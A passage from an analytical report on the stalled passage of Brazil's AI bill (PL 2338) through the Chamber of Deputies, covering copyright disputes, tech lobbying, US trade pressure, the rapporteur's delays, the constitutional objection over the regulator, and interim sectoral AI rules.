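The same dispute resumed in the Chamber. In late 2025 Deputy Vitor Lippi, of the centre-right PSDB, argued for rules that would neither harm artists nor raise developers' costs. His office later suggested settling the matter in the Copyright Law or through a compromise in the AI bill. In spring 2026 The Rio Times expected heavy pressure to amend the clause before any vote, and the software and farm groups were still asking for an opt-out or for the clause to be deleted.

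On 3 August 2026 Congress's advisory council on media held a debate on the bill, covered in Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026). The council's president, Patrícia Blanco, said it was waiting for the Chamber's report and would focus on copyright and the effect on professional journalism. Sérgio Branco, a co-founder of ITS Rio, supported openness about training data, which he thought would benefit the public as well as rights holders, but warned against requirements that would discourage companies from developing models in Brazil. His position suggests a possible compromise, since disclosing training data would cost companies much less than paying for all of it. Artists would still have reason to refuse, because disclosure alone would earn them nothing.

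### Visits to the Chamber

Lobbying is better documented in the Chamber than in the Senate because the Chamber releases visitor records that the Senate withholds. Aos Fatos' *How Big Tech Lobbying Shaped Brazilian Lawmakers’ Positions on AI Rules* lists lobbyists for Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI by name and uses the Chamber's records to count their visits. They made at least 83 between 20 May 2025, when the Chamber set up its Special Committee on the bill, and October, or three to four a week. Fifteen committee members' offices received them. A civil society representative complained that groups like theirs could afford to go only once, while the companies "are there every week".

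The count shows unequal access, but not how many visits concerned the AI bill. In the same months the Chamber was handling a bill to protect children online, and Google lobbyists visited that bill's rapporteur. The records also do not show whom people met, since visitors can move freely inside the building.

Aos Fatos goes further and concludes that deputies acted in the companies' favor after meeting with them. Its evidence is mostly timing. Lippi argued for lenient rules at a hearing on 2 September 2025, the day he met OpenAI's head of public policy for Latin America. His office replied that the meeting took place at 5.30 p.m., after the hearing, and that he already held these views. If the time is right, the meeting cannot explain what he said at the hearing.

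Adriana Ventura, the committee's vice chair, is a similar case. She called for fewer restrictions on AI in public security on the day she met OpenAI's chief economist. Earlier, in July, on the day an OpenAI lobbyist visited her office, she had asked the committee to invite experts including the law professor Juliano Maranhão, who later questioned whether training AI infringes copyright. But Maranhão had sat on the commission of jurists, whose draft allowed some data mining without payment. Ventura also belongs to Novo, a free-market party, and would probably have favored light rules without any visit.

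Luísa Canziani, who wrote the Chamber's 2021 bill of principles and now chairs the Special Committee, has closer ties to the companies. She used to lead a parliamentary group linked to them, and her father runs Paraná's state AI department, which has Google and IBM as partners. An IBM employee visited her office in June 2025, and IBM argued for looser risk categories at a hearing that September. Canziani said that she hears everyone and that no meeting had interfered with her views or the committee's work. She has favored light regulation since at least 2021.

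Núcleo also identified 75 government relations staff at 15 technology companies in Brazil by searching LinkedIn and following the site's recommendations from one profile to the next, Agência Pública reported. Meta had at least 19 and Google (including YouTube) 13. Two in three had previously worked in government. The true number of lobbyists is higher, because the method misses people without active profiles and everyone employed by trade associations. Half of the 75 took their jobs between 2021 and 2023, as the fight over the Fake News Bill intensified, so the companies did not build these teams for the AI bill alone.

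### The allegations about the rapporteur

The Chamber's rapporteur for the AI bill is Aguinaldo Ribeiro, of the right-wing party PP. Cleber Lourenço's *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs* (2026), published by the news site ICL Notícias on 27 November 2026, criticises his record. Most of the article concerns the digital markets bill, which unnamed people in the Chamber said Ribeiro was working to weaken.

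The article reports that Ribeiro favored looser AI rules and visited Google, Meta and Microsoft on a publicly funded trip. It adds that in February 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, made him rapporteur of Redata, a program of tax breaks for data centers. The original estimate was R$7.2 billion (about US$1.3 billion) in lost revenue between 2026 and 2028. Humberto Ribeiro, director of the campaign group Sleeping Giants Brasil, accused the deputy of working to hollow out AI regulation. He found it hard not to suspect that an economic sector's interests lay behind the deputy's work on all three bills.

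The pattern justifies scrutiny, but it does not prove the charge. The federal government itself proposed Redata, and Motta chose the rapporteur. The public funding of the deputy's trip is open to criticism because taxpayers bore the cost, but it also means that the companies did not pay for the travel.

Ribeiro, Canziani and Ventura met OpenAI executives on a trip to the US in September 2025, according to Aos Fatos. Ribeiro declared it an official mission and published a report of the meetings. Canziani said that the Free Market Parliamentary Front, a group of lawmakers, had paid for the travel. This may not be the trip that ICL Notícias describes, because Aos Fatos lists visits to other headquarters, including those of Anthropic, Nvidia and Apple, but not Google, Meta or Microsoft. Deputies had made such visits before. In 2023, a columnist for Intercept Brasil criticized a publicly funded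 trip to Silicon Valley shortly before debates on AI and other technology bills.

In June 2026, before the accusation, Ribeiro asked Congress to prioritize the data center incentives but ruled out adding them to the AI bill (Sobreira, *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*, 2026). That month he also called for a "living law" on AI at a forum in Lisbon (PB Agora, *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA*, 2026). The phrase presumably means a law that can change with the technology, which could justify either lighter rules or a regulator with broad powers to add new ones. On 3 December, six days after the ICL Notícias article, he joined a panel on AI law at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and promoted Brazil as a global reference on AI (PB Agora, *Nos EUA, Aguinaldo Ribeiro defende Brasil como referência no cenário global*, 2026).

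### Pressure from the United States

American trade associations have objected to the bill by name. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, did so in a report to the US government in October 2024, before the Senate had voted. In *A report shows that Trump’s move to investigate Brazil follows Big Tech’s*, the journalist Natalia Viana (2025) quotes CCIA's complaint of "excessive reporting obligations" for both high-risk and low-risk products. CCIA also objected to paying for any Brazilian content used in training, and asked the US government to monitor the rules. The version the Senate passed in December partly met the first complaint by making the preliminary assessment optional, but Viana does not connect that change to CCIA.

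In July 2025 President Trump ordered an investigation of Brazil's trade practices under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to penalize practices it considers unfair. CCIA welcomed the order within minutes. In August the Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2025) urged the US government to use the investigation as leverage against the AI bill, which it misnumbered as 2238/2023. It argued that the bill labels too many systems high-risk, does not clearly separate the duties of companies that build AI from those of companies that use it, and would apply the copyright rules retroactively. It opposed permanent tariffs without approval from the US Congress. The association NetChoice objected to "protectionist AI regulations with licensing fees".

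An alliance of American copyright owners, IIPA (2026), asked in its January 2026 recommendations on Brazil that AI legislation meet the intellectual property standards of the G7's Hiroshima process on AI. Not all of US industry is therefore lobbying for weaker copyright rules.

CCIA kept up its campaign in May 2026, warning in *Tax Related Barriers to Digital Infrastructure Investments in Brazil* (2026) that PL 2338 would "significantly restrict AI development and deployment". The same month, before Lula met Trump in Washington, CCIA (2026) listed "unbalanced AI regulations" among the Brazilian proposals that concerned it.

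On 1 June 2026 the US trade representative's office, USTR (2026), ruled that Brazilian practices were unreasonable in areas including digital trade, electronic payments, ethanol and deforestation. On 15 July it imposed a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods. The AI bill was not among the stated grounds for the tariff, so weakening the bill would not remove any of them. In comments filed on 1 July, CCIA (2026) acknowledged that the ruling had not addressed AI regulation, and asked the office to keep raising the subject with Brazil.

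## Why the Chamber of Deputies has not voted (March 2025 to December 2026)

The Chamber has had the bill for more than twenty months without voting on it. The immediate reason is that Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the rapporteur, has not published the report and revised text that deputies would vote on. A constitutional objection, the need for a deal with the Senate and the October 2026 elections each explain part of the delay.

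### The missed dates

Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, created the Special Committee on 4 April 2025. Such a committee replaces the standing committees when a bill falls under several of them. Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025) provides for 34 full members. The first list included six from the Liberal Party, which leads the opposition, and five from the alliance around President Lula's Workers' Party, so the parties in between would decide any close vote. Motta chose Ribeiro, who had been rapporteur of Brazil's tax reform. Congresso em Foco noted that a special committee usually has 40 plenary sessions to finish its work, though this can be extended.

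The committee first met on 20 May 2025. A week later it adopted a plan with three stages: hearings from June to September, then the report, then a debate and vote in committee. The hearings ran on schedule. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted twelve by 30 September, and the committee also held a seminar in Fortaleza in November. The report stage has now lasted fourteen months.

Motta and Ribeiro agreed that the report would come out on 19 May 2026 and that the plenary would vote on 27 May, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). Neither happened on schedule. The bill was back on the agenda for the second week of June, but on 9 June Motta ruled out a vote that week. He gave three reasons, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026): Ribeiro had not finished the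 report, other business was blocking the agenda, and talks with the Senate were continuing.

Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that by mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the elections. In late August it still had no date. Senator Eduardo Gomes, the Senate's rapporteur, said on 11 November that a vote in 2026 was possible. By 5 December there was still no report or date for the vote, and the parliamentary year ends on 22 December.

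### The objection about the regulator

Under Article 61 of the Constitution, only the president can propose laws that create federal bodies. A senator proposed the AI bill, and the Senate's text gives new regulatory powers to the ANPD, the data protection authority. Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act* warns that this may be a "vício de iniciativa", a defect in who proposed the bill. The Supreme Court has held that a president's signature does not cure this defect, so even if Lula had signed the bill, a company fined under the law could have challenged the regulator's right to fine it.

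The government responded on 8 December 2025 with its own bill, PL 6237/2025, to set up the SIA, the national system of AI regulators. According to the bill's statement of reasons, summarized in Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance*, the executive must be ready to implement whichever model Congress adopts. The bill's reference to "new" high-risk uses presupposes the list in PL 2338, so the two bills depend on each other.

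The government's bill also changes the Senate's design. *Indicação nº 121/2025* (Marques Junior, 2025) reproduces the text, which puts a Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence at the top of the system. Its members would be the heads of up to five ministries and of the ANPD. The council would approve the strategic guidelines that regulators carry out, and could require them to consider updating the high-risk list. Two committees, one of scientists and one of people from business and civil society, would give non-binding advice.

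The ANPD would write binding general rules on matters such as the form of impact assessments and the reporting of serious incidents. The division of work with sector regulators would stay much as in the Senate's text. For a hospital diagnostic tool, for example, the ANPD would set the general format of the impact assessment, while the health regulator would add medical requirements, supervise the tool and impose any penalties. For an app that no sector regulator covers, the ANPD would do all of this itself.

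Regulators could still add high-risk uses, but they would have to weigh the practical difficulties for affected companies and give them a transition period. Regulators could also relax or waive obligations within the council's guidelines. This gives ministers considerable influence over how strict the law is in practice, so deputies who distrust the government of the day have a reason to resist it.

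The constitutional problem is serious, but it does not explain the missed dates of May 2026, because the government had proposed a remedy more than five months earlier. The remedy may have slowed Ribeiro more than the problem did, since he now has to reconcile two designs for the same system. Data Privacy Brasil, a civil society group, had already given the committee's advisers proposed wording for much of the bill in October 2025, including about twenty pages on the SIA.

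### The disputes Ribeiro would have to settle

The law firm Barbieri Advogados lists five parts of the bill that the Chamber is most likely to change: copyright, credit scoring, liability, workers' protections and the role of the ANPD. The Senate formally settled all five in December 2024, but someone wants to reopen each one. Consumer groups want credit scoring back on the high-risk list, unions want stronger labour rules, and technology companies want to pay less for training data.

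Each change Ribeiro makes to satisfy one of these groups also makes it harder to reach agreement with the Senate. Deputies who rewrite the bill without consulting senators risk seeing their work undone, so Motta's wish for a deal first is reasonable. But this problem arises with any bill that starts in the Senate, and it is hard to negotiate without a report. The need for the Senate's agreement better explains why Motta would not rush a vote in June than why Ribeiro had no report by then.

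A deal may also not last. In October, voters elected two senators per state, filling 54 of the 81 seats, and the winners take office in February 2027. Rodrigo Pacheco, the bill's author, has already left for the federal audit court, so artists can no longer count on him to protect the copyright chapter when the bill returns to the Senate.

The 37 other bills attached to PL 2338 are less of an obstacle than they appear. Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) gives the number as of 1 October. The Chamber's standing orders require related bills to be processed together and give a Senate bill precedence over the Chamber's own. Ribeiro must give an opinion on all of them, but he can do so in a single report and reject most in a sentence. The number of attached bills is also partly a result of the delay, because deputies keep filing AI bills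 while PL 2338 is pending.

### The calendar, and a bill that did pass

The blocked agenda that Motta mentioned in June results from rules in the constitution. The president can declare one of the government's own bills urgent, and if a house does not vote on it within 45 days, most other votes there must wait. Overdue provisional measures, which are presidential decrees with the force of law, can also block votes. Either blockage ends when the house deals with the overdue item, so it can explain a few weeks of delay but not the months that followed.

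The elections explain more of the delay. All 513 seats in the Chamber were at stake on 4 October, and deputies spend much of August and September campaigning in their states. In March, Barbieri Advogados expected the chance to pass the bill to end in August, after which it would most likely slip to 2027. But the campaign cannot explain why no report appeared in May, or why none has appeared since deputies returned.

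The digital markets bill, PL 4675/2025, is a useful test of these explanations. It would give the competition authority, Cade, more power over the largest platforms, and it also divided the Chamber. On 17 November Motta postponed the vote for lack of consensus while the rapporteur negotiated with the parties (Oliveira and Feitosa, 2026, *Sem consenso, votação do PL das big techs é adiada na Câmara*). A week later the Chamber postponed it again, and the rapporteur expected a vote the following week (Altoé, 2026, *Câmara adia novamente votação do projeto de lei de mercados digitais*). The Chamber passed the bill on 3 December, sixteen days after the first of these postponements.

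So in the weeks after the election the Chamber had the time and the will to pass a contested technology law. Three features of the digital markets bill probably helped it. Its text was close enough to completion for parties to bargain over. It came from the executive, so it avoided the constitutional objection and the government had a stronger reason to push for it. And because the president's bills start in the Chamber, deputies will have the last word on any changes the Senate makes to it. The AI bill also covers far more of the economy, from hospitals to police forces, so more groups have a reason to object to it.

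The Chamber has meanwhile moved ahead with smaller AI bills. In June its science committee approved a consumer rights bill that includes human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). In August the same committee approved PL 6706/25, which would apply data protection rules to the data that AI systems use. If both passed, they would regulate some of what the general law would cover and could weaken the case for it, though neither would replace it.

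### Ribeiro's case for a flexible law

Ribeiro has set out his approach in speeches but has not published a draft. Besides calling for a "living law" in Lisbon, he argued at a conference in Brasília on 11 November that ordinary legislation cannot keep up with the technology and that the rules need flexible mechanisms for frequent updates. Borges (2026), in *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro*, also reports that he thinks lawmakers have no settled models to follow. He warned that some companies have trouble controlling their systems, and said that people must not delegate their responsibilities to machines.

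The Senate's text already does some of what he asks, since it has an extendable high-risk list and provides for periodic reviews of the law. Ribeiro could go further, for instance by moving more of the duties from the statute into regulations. That would make the law easier to update but more dependent on the ANPD and the council of ministers, whose powers are still in dispute. Anyone who wants a living law therefore has particular reason to want the government's bill on the SIA to pass.

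Pacheco starts from the same premise but reaches a different conclusion about timing. *Pacheco defende marco legal para IA e alerta para riscos* (Bernardes, 2026) reports that in June he called for a law that could "start this discipline and evolve over time". He warned that a lack of clear rules could threaten democracy and institutions, especially where AI is combined with social media. His argument about timing is the better one. If the technology will keep changing, waiting will not make the right rules clear, and small mistakes do less harm in a law that regulators can update.

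Gomes took a middle position at the November conference. He said that inadequate rules can cause problems just as a lack of rules can, and that Congress should preserve the work of the first phase of debate (Borges, 2026, *Senador Eduardo Gomes defende regulação da IA com controle humanoo*). He may have been politely warning the Chamber not to start over.

### Is the delay prudent?

Some critics of the bill would rather wait than pass it as it stands. A commentary in Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) argued in May that if the Chamber left the text unchanged, a law meant to provide predictability might create uncertainty instead. The scope of the copyright rules is unresolved and the regulator's powers are in doubt, which supports this argument. But a rapporteur can fix these drafting problems in much less than fourteen months.

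Europe's experience is relevant because so much of the bill comes from there. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, largely because the technical standards were not ready. This is a fair reason for Brazilian deputies to avoid deadlines that nobody can meet, but a weak reason for having no law. The EU had already passed its Act, and the Act's bans had applied since February 2025. Brazil could likewise pass its bill and give companies a long transition.

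Barbieri Advogados estimate that meaningful enforcement of the AI law might not start until 2030 or later, even if Congress passed it in 2026. They base this on Brazil's data protection law, which Congress passed in 2018. The ANPD began work in 2020 and issued its first significant penalty in 2023.

Luís Roberto Barroso, a former Supreme Court justice, is more optimistic about an agreement. He told reporters in November that people of good faith could reach consensus whether they were conservative or progressive, and gave child pornography and incitement to suicide as things nobody would defend (Lima, 2026, *Barroso vê 'boa-fé' para regular IA apesar de divergências*). He is probably right about those examples, but the government and the opposition disagree over how much power a regulator should have, which good faith does not settle.

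### What governs AI in the meantime

Even without the bill, Brazil's data protection law, consumer code and Civil Code apply to AI, and several regulators have added their own rules, most of which TozziniFreire describes.

The strictest of these are in medicine. A Federal Council of Medicine resolution, in force since 26 August 2026, allows AI only as a support tool and leaves the final decision on diagnosis and treatment to the physician. AI systems may not communicate a diagnosis, prognosis or treatment decision directly to a patient. Hospitals and clinics that develop or buy AI must set up internal procedures for safety, quality and ethics.

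A regulation published by the telecoms agency Anatel in April 2025 requires telecoms companies to follow eight principles, including non-discrimination, privacy and transparency, but they are as vague as those in the Chamber's 2021 bill. The securities regulator, CVM, has so far only created a division whose tasks include writing guidelines on AI.

Since 2024 the electoral court has banned deepfakes in campaigns and required labels on other synthetic material. Startupi described the court's demands on companies for the 2026 elections as immediate and severe. On 10 November the court fined Meta R$7.5 million for disobeying its orders during the presidential campaign. The fine shows the court is willing to act against a large platform, but it is not evidence of how well the court's AI rules worked.

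The ANPD has meanwhile set up a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test products under its supervision. It chose Metatext, which works on the security of AI agents; Synapse AI, which manages railways in real time; and Prevvine, which makes a medical assistant. The first cycle began in March 2026 and dealt mostly with setting up the tests. In its report of 2 July, the ANPD found, among other things, that the companies needed to communicate better with the University of São Paulo center involved in the project. The sandbox is due to end this month. It has given the ANPD some practice before it takes on a much larger job, but because all three companies volunteered, the agency cannot learn from them how it would handle a company that resists.

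These rules protect patients better than before, but if an algorithm closes a courier's account or rejects a job applicant, that person can still rely only on general law.

### What happens on 1 February 2027

The deputies elected in October take office on 1 February 2027. The Chamber archives many of its unfinished bills at the end of each four-year legislature, but Article 105 of its standing orders exempts bills that came from the Senate. PL 2338 will therefore survive, and the Senate's approval will stand. The same article exempts bills from the executive, so the SIA bill will survive too, although the government in office next year could withdraw it.

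The Special Committee will end with the legislature at the latest, as all temporary committees must under Article 22, and Ribeiro's appointment as its rapporteur will end with it. The Chamber's next president can create a new committee and choose another rapporteur, or reappoint Ribeiro if he is still a deputy. The records of the hearings will remain available, but a new rapporteur would not be bound by Ribeiro's work and might want to hold new hearings.

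If deputies approve an urgency request, the bill can also skip the committee stage and go straight to the plenary, where a rapporteur gives an opinion on the committee's behalf. Deputies can do this before 22 December or next year, but they still need a text that most of them are willing to support.
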